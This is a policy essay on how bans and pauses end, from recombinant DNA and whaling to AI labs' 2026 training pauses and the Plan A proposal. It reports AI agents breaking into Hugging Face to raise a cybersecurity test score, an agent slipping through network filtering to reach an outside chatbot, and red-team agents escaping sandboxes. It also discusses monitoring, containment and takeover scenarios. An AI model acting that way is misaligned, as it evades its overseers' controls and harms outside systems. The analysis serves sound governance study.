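The people who ended the halt mostly wanted to do the experiments themselves. They knew the subject and reached a decision in four days, but not everyone accepted their judgment. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments in the city. A panel of residents heard evidence for months, and in early 1977 the council allowed the experiments with some extra precautions.

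Researchers resumed recombinant DNA work at about the same time and under similar rules. The best-known breach came after the pause, when groups were racing to put the insulin gene into bacteria. By 1977 several groups were trying, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The rules also affected who won the race. A Harvard team that worked with human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. The young company Genentech built its gene from chemicals, a method the rules hardly restricted, and announced bacterial human insulin in 1978.

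### The bird flu pause, 2012–13

In 2011 two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin and Tokyo. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others copy the work.

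On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments discuss the risks. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting recommended a longer pause. The 60 days ended in March with the discussion unfinished, and the researchers did not restart. The pause lasted 369 days, about six times as long as announced.

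So the researchers did not rush as the known end date approached, and did not restart when it came. They depended on public funders and journals that were watching them closely, so restarting early could have lost them funding and publications. The two leading teams had also finished their main experiments before the pause, and published them in May and June 2012. They gave up a year of follow-up work but kept their lead. An AI company that pauses just after finishing its best model is in a similar position.

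Forty researchers jointly ended the pause in a letter on 23 January 2013, judging that its aims had been met in some countries and nearly met in others. They wrote that researchers whose governments had not yet decided on safety conditions, including anyone with American funding, should keep waiting. Fouchier could therefore restart with European money while scientists who relied on American grants could not. The American health department published its criteria about a month later.

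The next pause began in October 2014, when the United States government stopped new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous and asked researchers to pause existing ones voluntarily. It lifted the halt more than three years later, in December 2017, after writing a procedure for reviewing such proposals. The government alone decided when to end the pause, and laboratories that did not need its money were free to continue throughout.

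### The whaling moratorium

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, whose member governments set catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. It also promised to assess the effects on whale stocks "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider new limits. Changing the limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast.

The commission's scientists assessed several whale stocks and worked out a cautious method for calculating catch limits. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt it, and the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method a year later but wanted rules on inspection before it would allow any hunting. Talks on those rules broke down in 2006. By then many members opposed commercial whaling in principle, so no estimate of whale numbers was likely to change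 their votes. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to allow some commercial hunting again. The proposal needed 51 votes to pass and got 27, with 41 against.

The whaling treaty exempts a government from an International Whaling Commission decision if it objects in time. Norway objected to the moratorium on commercial whaling but still stopped commercial hunting after the 1987 season. It resumed in 1993, arguing that minke whales in its waters were plentiful. Iceland, which had not objected, left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

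Japan objected too, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened to keep its boats out of American fishing grounds. It stopped commercial whaling in 1988. By then it was hunting under a clause that allows catches for research, and it sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic program in 2014. Japan left the commission on 30 June 2019 and started commercial hunting in its own waters the next day.

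None of the three countries resumed commercial whaling before the promised review. Norway and Iceland left the ban after 1990 passed without new limits, when it was becoming clear that the majority might never agree to any. They left because they expected the ban to continue, whereas the unraveling argument predicts that parties leave because they expect it to end. A ban that renews by default therefore risks driving out parties that expected it to be temporary.

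The departures did not end the moratorium. A Norwegian catch does no harm to a country that doesn't want to hunt whales, and the market for the meat is small. A state that left a ban on general AI would alarm all the others, so the whaling record is weak evidence about whether such a ban could survive its first departure.

Secret cheating under the commission had also lasted for decades before the moratorium. Soviet fleets killed roughly 180,000 more whales than they reported between the late 1940s and the 1970s. The practice largely stopped after governments began putting foreign observers on whaling ships in 1972. Outsiders learned its scale only in the 1990s, when Russian scientists published the true figures.

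### Pledges to pause AI development

No leading AI developer paused after the 2023 letter. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but it went on extending GPT-4. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

In a policy first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

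The change matters because the leading companies are usually close together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a six-week delay very substantial because the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, the exception would apply most of the time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, mentions the company's later pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and argues that it would never have to keep the pledge because at least one rival would refuse.

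### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In early August OpenAI found that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It then stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

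OpenAI reported on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wanted evidence from smaller runs that its safeguards worked and that the models behaved as intended, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It later reported restarting the run on 28 August.

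Some of the slowdown continued after the pause ended. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in training, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running them. Staff are expected to stop the activity if an alert points to a serious breach and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. A rival without such monitoring would avoid that cost whether or not anyone was pausing.

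The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) ("OpenAI again pauses frontier model training") reports that an agent exploited a gap in the network filtering of its test environment to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, but its public products were unaffected. It decided to abandon the training run in which the incident happened and start a new one.

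OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so for 22 days rivals had no public confirmation that it was training again. A rival that had stopped out of solidarity would have been holding back alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they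 had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pre-training for its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident or credible threat had prompted the decision.

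Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next AI model by at least six weeks. By then it had moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic would wait longer if these improvements were not good enough by January.

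Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, they would make up for only part of the lost time.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, since only the company knows the original date and will know when training starts. The article also claims that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October. It argues that this suggests the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

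The table compares the pauses by how they end. In each case the company that paused also decides when to resume.

| Pause | Length | Condition for resuming | When the public learned that it had ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards and more evidence of alignment | In August and September |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Fixes to the flaws that its test agents found | 22 days after the restart |
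| Anthropic, next pre-training run, from November 2026 | At least six weeks | Satisfactory security and alignment | Still in force in early December |

### Whether rivals gained

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that slowing down set them back. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say the September pause did real competitive harm. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei estimated that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026. The leaders of both companies want credit for restraint, so they have a reason to emphasise what they gave up.

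Outsiders can see little of the effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, but it must have finished training the model earlier. In August both companies were holding back some work, so neither was racing against a rival that had stopped. A delay in pre-training also takes a long time to affect products. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, cites an estimate that the effects of extending Anthropic's delay beyond January might appear in the second half of 2027.

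Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slower development would suit the companies, because each new model costs more than the last and investors want to see a path to profit. If he is right, some of these pauses were less of a sacrifice than they seemed.

Short unilateral pauses are a weak test of whether a treaty would hold. They lasted days or weeks, while the proposed bans would last years, long enough for advances in chips and algorithms to change the balance. The companies kept selling products and doing smaller-scale research. No rival had promised anything in return, so nobody could defect, and each company could restart whenever it liked. The pauses do show that a company frightened of its own models will sometimes give up a few weeks in a close race, but they don't show whether two governments would give up ten years.

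*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme for shared pauses, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops certain work, the others are notified and stop related work too, and all of them resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. In September 2026 OpenAI carried out the first part of this scheme alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the August pauses that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than ad hoc decisions to slow down.

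### The proposals of 30 November 2026

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Amodei's essay and the OpenAI statement are attempts to describe what such pacing could involve.

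Amodei still rejects a halt, but he wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. He would also let the authorities block the training or release of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

His remaining proposal is a small temporary ban with a known end. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, during which its staff may use a new model only for safety and security research.

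A company that broke such a rule near the end would gain a few days, which is probably not worth the penalty. Telling one kind of research from another is a harder problem. Tech Trenches compares the 14-day rule to written instructions for coding agents, which the agents sometimes ignore, and notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Independent evaluators might be able to check those decisions.

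If every company waited equally long, the leader would keep its lead because it would finish waiting first. But American law would not bind a Chinese developer. Finke puts the American lead at seven months, and two 90-day waits could use up most of it, although the companies would keep working with their older models during the waits.

Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. To move up a level, a company would first have to show safeguards against the risks of that level, starting with evidence that people can see and understand what the model is doing. This is a conditional ban that ends in steps. Companies could often see the next step coming, so they would have a reason to compete to get their safeguards ready first. This would be better than most kinds of competition, unless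 companies rushed the safeguards.

Such limits need a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A member of METR, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this much better than measuring computing power alone because it also captures gains from better algorithms, which a cap on training operations misses.

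But perplexity covers only pre-training. OpenAI's own figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4, released in 2023, and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit on perplexity would have missed that progress. Developers also split text into pieces in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare and would give a government plenty of grounds to dispute a rival's score.

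The two companies differ most on enforcement. According to UA.News, Amodei wants public authorities to have the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI doesn't specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Competitors who agreed among themselves to slow down might be accused of acting as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Until they get an answer, each company can avoid that legal risk only by pausing on its own.

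## Lifting a ban jointly or in stages

The AI companies that paused in 2026 kept the right to decide for themselves when to restart. Governments that banned general AI together could agree to lift the ban together, under rules that left little to gain from starting early. Any rules would have to account for the chips and methods that accumulate during a ban.

### What builds up during a ban

The burst of progress that could follow a ban, called the overhang, would come mainly from chips that factories kept making during the ban so companies could run existing models.

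Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, estimates how sudden that progress could be. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments held back progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make AI-driven research about five times as fast. The table applies that estimate to a year's worth of AI-driven progress and compares it with Gan's assumption that research capacity grows only with the square root of computing power.

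| Ban ends in | Computing power compared with 2030 | Time for a year's progress, AI Futures Project's estimate | Time for a year's progress, Gan's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4 days |

Nobody has observed an overhang of this kind, and the most extreme figures are hard to believe. To do a year's research in 14 hours, AI systems would have to finish in minutes experiments that now take days or weeks, and some of those can't be split among more chips. The stock of chips might also grow more slowly under a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of Plan A, thinks leading companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training, so a ban would remove a large part of the demand for chips. But he expects existing models alone to change the economy about as much as the internet did, which would require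 many chips.

Unused algorithms can also accumulate during a ban. Under Plan A, companies could keep inventing algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A party that broke the agreement could use all the forbidden algorithms at once.

Chips accumulated during a ban, known as overhang, make a lead more valuable. If they raised the value of a month's lead from 3 to 25 in the 24-month illustration, a rival would have to notice a breach within about a week instead of three months.

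How much a burst of AI progress after a ban matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the ban. Forethought points out that if extinction is 99% likely even without the ban, a faster burst can't make things much worse. If the risk is 10% because a chip shortage would have kept progress gradual, a ban that removes the shortage could raise the risk a lot. Some opponents of a pause also expect governments to see the burst coming and keep extending the ban to avoid it.

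### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a year-by-year story in which the United States makes wise choices and other countries respond as the writers think they would. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, explains the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He and his co-authors think governments have a 5–20% chance of adopting something like it, and Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

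The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and move them into licensed data centers that both sides could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the project expects to find 98.5% of the existing chips. The monitoring devices would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, they would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center.

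Development would stop completely for about six months in 2029. When it resumed, data centers that serve customers would keep their work private, as they do now, but those that train models would publish logs of everything they did. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits by auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits. An auditor might also accept dangerous training as harmless safety research, whereas a rival company reading the logs would have a strong incentive to point it out.

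From the early 2030s, the two governments would cap AI capability and raise the cap together at the same rate. Anyone in the world could use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s, the governments would pause for five years at AI that matches top human experts in almost every profession. Gan's model tests this pause.

The pause limits only the capability of the best models. People could still make more copies of the AI and more robots for it to run. In the story, governments eventually limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

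### How the Plan A pause would end

The expert-level AIs, possibly billions of them, would spend the pause doing alignment research. Nobody would have to trust them at first, because they would work in data centers designed to keep them from escaping, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them and people tested the security for weaknesses. As the AIs became more trustworthy, researchers would rely on them more, ideally to design a new kind of AI that is provably aligned.

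Under Plan A, governments would move on from the pause once they were very certain that AIs were fully aligned, which the project guesses would be in 2040. If researchers hadn't solved alignment by then, the pause could go on indefinitely, so Plan A is a conditional ban even though its title contains a date.

No government would decide on its own to restart. Once people trusted the aligned AIs, they would give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the use of nuclear weapons, while presidents and party leaders kept making ordinary policy. The AIs would then judge when it was safe to build superintelligence. In the story, they begin building it soon after the handover, but Alexander thinks they should wait until 2100 if necessary. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the project seems to deliberately avoid calling the handover wise.

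If the handover worked, states would no longer control the restart, so they would not be tempted to go first in the last month of the ban. But the temptation would move to the months before the handover. A government that disliked the values other countries were giving their AIs, or that didn't want to give up control of its weapons, would have its last chance to act then. With open research logs, it could also see the handover coming.

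Until then, Plan A spreads power by letting several companies in several countries reach the same level. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040, China 20% and the rest of the world 45%. Each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and other countries could see what it allowed and press it to change its decisions.

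Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks any plan for building superintelligence has this problem, and that anyone who finds it unacceptable should support a total halt.

### Why the project does not propose a total halt

The project calls a total halt Plan S. Kokotajlo's main objection is that it probably wouldn't last, and that AI development would then resume at full speed. Alexander adds that better chips and algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't keep up with that.

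The possibility of a secret program is another reason to continue AI development. Such a program would eventually overtake the open projects under a total halt, but under Plan A they could adjust their speed to stay ahead of it. Alexander says that, by the project's calculations, a program using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed would need somewhat more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

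The table's two assumptions give similar answers. A program with 1.5% of the main projects' computing power would work at 12% of their speed by Gan's rule and at 5% by the AI Futures Project's, so it would need 8 to 19 years to do one year of their work. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about the open questions, reports that team members had different intuitions about secret programs and remain quite uncertain.

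Kokotajlo doesn't rule out a total halt. He wrote that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A" and told 80,000 Hours that he might change his mind if he were convinced that states could keep an agreement for decades.

The project has also tested the plan in role-playing games, with players acting as governments, companies and AIs. About ten of its hundred or so games began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of them, however, the players restricted computing power heavily without monitoring how companies used it. Few researchers could experiment with AI, so after several years they had learned little about alignment. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. A handful of games run by the plan's own writers is weak evidence, but the sequence is plausible. An election ended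 American participation in the Iran deal in much the same way.

### What critics say about open research

Some critics think Plan A regulates the wrong thing. One commenter on the project's announcement expects published research to lead to an algorithm so efficient that people could build superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Kokotajlo replied that limiting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge risks, but he was open to the idea if governments were willing and found a way to reduce that harm.

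Another commenter asked what would keep such a deal stable once the efficient algorithm existed. Both governments would know the algorithm and could run it in secret, so each would have to fear its own superintelligence enough to hold back even though the other might not. This is a serious problem for any ban that relies on counting chips. If research were open, all governments and everyone else would learn of the discovery at the same time.

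Kokotajlo thinks open research is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the testing group METR, suggests outside auditors as a fallback, preferably with assessors embedded in the companies. Auditors would see less than they would if research were open, and each government would have to trust the auditors its rival had let in.

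Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. He expects this to slow China too, since much of its progress comes from copying American work. Semafor reports that critics who want faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

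Plan A addresses the overhang by making it reversible. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy the other's new data centers, leaving both with about as much computing power as they had before the deal. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. One method is to design new chips that stop working unless the rival country keeps sending them a code. Another is to build the new data centers abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them without firing missiles at a city. Kokotajlo suggests using both methods.

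A threat to destroy a government's new data centers would give it more to lose by breaking the ban first. In the 24-month illustration, suppose that losing the data centers is a loss of 100 for the government and that a month's lead is worth 3. If its rival takes six months to notice a breach, a 6% chance that the rival would carry out the threat is enough to deter cheating. If the overhang makes a month's lead worth 25, the chance has to be at least 18%, even if the rival notices within a month. If the rival takes six months, even certain destruction wouldn't deter cheating.

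Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A violator could copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before it lost its data centers, disable the switches beforehand, and send troops to defend the buildings. With an overhang as large as Plan A's, a few days' delay might be too long.

Its main concern, however, is that the victim would choose not to act. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centers and lose its own in retaliation, or keep its own and join the race. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks would here stop the victim from punishing the cheat. To keep the cheat from recovering quickly, the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

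China would have a further reason to hesitate. Both countries would keep their pre-deal chips in storage, but China's stored chips would have a tenth as much computing power as those of the United States. In 2040 China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, so destroying everything new would reverse most of its relative gain.

Kokotajlo replies that the cost has to be high, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centers over tariffs. If the cost is high, they would act only against something they feared more than the economic damage. He describes a case in which alignment research has gone well, a new American president favors AI, and companies start letting AI improve itself. Other countries aren't convinced that this is safe, but they aren't frightened enough to wreck their economies over it. Kokotajlo argues that the danger is then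 fairly low by assumption, and that the world would still have gained several years of slower AI progress.

That is a reasonable answer about the danger of losing control of AI, but it also describes a successful defection. In Gan's simulation, a threat to restart isn't credible while a race would probably be fatal. A threat to destroy chips, by contrast, is most credible while people are terrified of AI, and becomes less so as safety research succeeds and the end of the ban approaches. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without asking anyone. This would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy.

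Forethought would rather prevent the overhang by having governments ban new data centers and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If that proved more dangerous than expected, governments could allow more chips later, but giving up chips they already had would be very hard.

Kokotajlo calls this alternative very reasonable but sees drawbacks. Governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm. New methods are also more likely than larger versions of the same models to break existing safety techniques. Some safety techniques may need ten times as much computing power, which would be easy to afford after a year or two of new chips and very expensive without them.

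Forethought concedes that algorithms would leak to secret programs more easily. A Lightcone staff member, whose organization helped produce Plan A, favors a similar variant and guesses that strict limits on chips could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Limiting chips looks better for keeping a ban intact until its end, because a smaller overhang makes a head start less useful and leaves more time to respond.

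### How each design changes the temptation

The table shows how each design would change the three quantities that decide whether the ban holds in the 24-month illustration.

| Design | Value of a month's lead | Time to notice a breach | Loss from breaking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the limit in steps | Lower for each step | About the same | Higher, because later steps are at stake |
| Shared access to new systems | Lower | Shorter if the research is open too | Higher if others can withdraw access |
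| Single joint project | Much lower | Shorter, because any other large program is illegal | Higher, because the cheat loses its place |
| Limits built into chips | Lower, because a cheat has fewer chips | Shorter for declared chips | About the same |
| Destroying new chips | Lower | About the same | Much higher if the threat is credible |

### Raising the limit in steps

If governments lift a ban in four steps of equal value, a month's lead on one step is worth 0.75 instead of 3, which is less than the value of a month of restraint. Nobody would gain by reaching the next step early, however long a rival took to notice. A party could still ignore the steps and work secretly toward the most powerful system, which would be worth just as much as before. But rivals would already have staff and machines training models near the current limit, so they could respond faster than after a total halt.

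The steps would be hard to make equal in value. Progress speeds up toward the end in Gan's model, so steps of equal size in training operations could leave most of the value in the last one. Unraveling could start there, because no later step would be at stake. A sensible schedule would make the steps smaller over time.

Steps can also use up an overhang gradually, but this may take years. Suppose the chips available at the end of a ban would allow training runs 100 times larger than the limit. If the parties tripled the limit every six months, they would close the gap in about two years if factories made no more chips. Computing power grows about fivefold a year in the early part of Plan A, and at that rate closing the gap would take about eight years. At the slower growth of the late 2030s, it would take less than three. An agreement to lift a ban in steps therefore needs either large steps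 or a limit on new chips.

Each step would also start a small race, as could the levels that Altman and Brockman propose. Plan A requires both governments to raise the ceiling at the same time, which makes an accidental jump unlikely but lets the government that is behind delay every step.

The two governments could also disagree about whether a new method counts as a step. Kokotajlo imagines a company in China developing AI that keeps learning on the job, which would make it more capable and break many safety techniques. If the Chinese regulator approved it and the American one objected, the United States could protest, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the chips. He expects moderately frightening work to go ahead and only the most frightening to stop. If so, a party could raise the limit a little at a time without provoking a response.

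### Sharing the first systems

If every country could use the first models trained after a ban, countries would gain less by training them first. They would also have another reason to comply, since a country that broke the rules would risk losing access. This works only for systems developed openly, because a government that built a better model in secret wouldn't share it.

The value of sharing also depends on what countries receive. If a country can only send questions to a model, the company that runs it or that company's government could cut off access during a crisis. A country that had the model's weights would be safer from this, but it could also adapt the model for its own purposes. Plan A goes further and publishes the training methods, so that other companies can build equivalent models.

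Lifting a ban jointly or in stages helps the weaker party more, which could make the stronger one refuse. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China almost catch up with the United States in computing power and fully catch up in algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race because its industry is larger, and Forethought fears this would lead to a single global dictator. It still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises the risk of a global dictator.

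### A single joint project

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes a more centralized arrangement, in which nations would hand certain kinds of advanced AI development to one international institution and make them illegal everywhere else. Inspectors would no longer have to judge whether a large training run elsewhere was within the rules, because any such run would be a violation.

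A joint project could also erase a secret head start quickly. By Gan's rule, a hidden program with 1.5% of the joint project's computing power would make about seven months' worth of full-speed progress during a five-year ban. The overhang of accumulated chips makes an ordinary restart dangerous, but if it let the joint project work ten times as fast, the project could cover the same ground in about three weeks.

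But defection could come from inside the project. The country hosting the data center could seize it, and although everyone would notice at once, that wouldn't help if the system was already powerful enough to be decisive. Members could also bring their scientists home with what they had learned, or copy the weights and carry on alone. These risks grow as the project succeeds, because there is more to gain from taking it over. Splitting the work among several sites would make seizing any one of them less useful, but it would also give more governments the chance to take part of the project.

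Members would also have to agree on whose values the AI should have and who could give it orders. Kokotajlo does not want all the best AI in one institution, because whoever controlled it would have enormous power over everyone else. That is partly why Plan A relies on competing companies.

Members of a joint project may keep working separately. Perhaps four of the AI Futures Project's roughly one hundred games ended with an international group planning a safe restart while the United States, China or both ran a secret program on smuggled chips. In these games, players agreed to cooperate only after an AI had escaped onto the internet, and they had no time to play out what happened next.

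### Limits built into chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because developers of frontier AI need it. Governments can track where chips go or change how they are designed, an approach known as hardware-enabled mechanisms. The inference-only chips of the hardwired pause are a rigid version. A flexible version would enforce a limit that the parties could change. No chip would join a training run above the limit until it received a new setting approved by all the parties.

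Locked chips would do the most to prevent open defection. A government that expelled inspectors from an ordinary data center could start training the same day, but one with locked chips would first have to break the locks or build new chips. Raising the limit would also be simple, because every chip could receive the new setting at the same time.

A secret program would have to rely on chips that inspectors had missed. In the illustration, a month of hidden work is worthwhile only if the program runs at more than a third of full speed, which by Gan's rule takes about 11% of full computing power. If inspectors accounted for 98.5% of a rival's chips, the remaining 1.5% would be too little to make cheating worthwhile. But if the overhang made a month's lead worth 25, that 1.5% would be enough for a program that could stay hidden for three months.

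The locks would have to withstand governments that have years to study the chips in their own buildings, and Forethought warns that a violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for flaws. Chips already in use would have no locks. If each party had to approve every change, any of them could demand concessions for its consent. Requiring only a majority would prevent this, but a party that expected to be outvoted might not install the chips.

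### More than two parties

Plan A begins with the United States and China, and would later include every country with a major AI program or a role in the chip supply chain. Other countries would receive data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. This might persuade most of them, because few could build advanced AI alone. A country that refused could still get published algorithms, and any chips it made itself would have no built-in limits.

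The more successfully Plan A spread AI around the world, the more complicated the deal would become, because more states would have enough chips and knowledge to break out. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up. Some European data centers would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so neither country could destroy all of them alone. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, and it couldn't stop China and Europe if they broke the agreement together.
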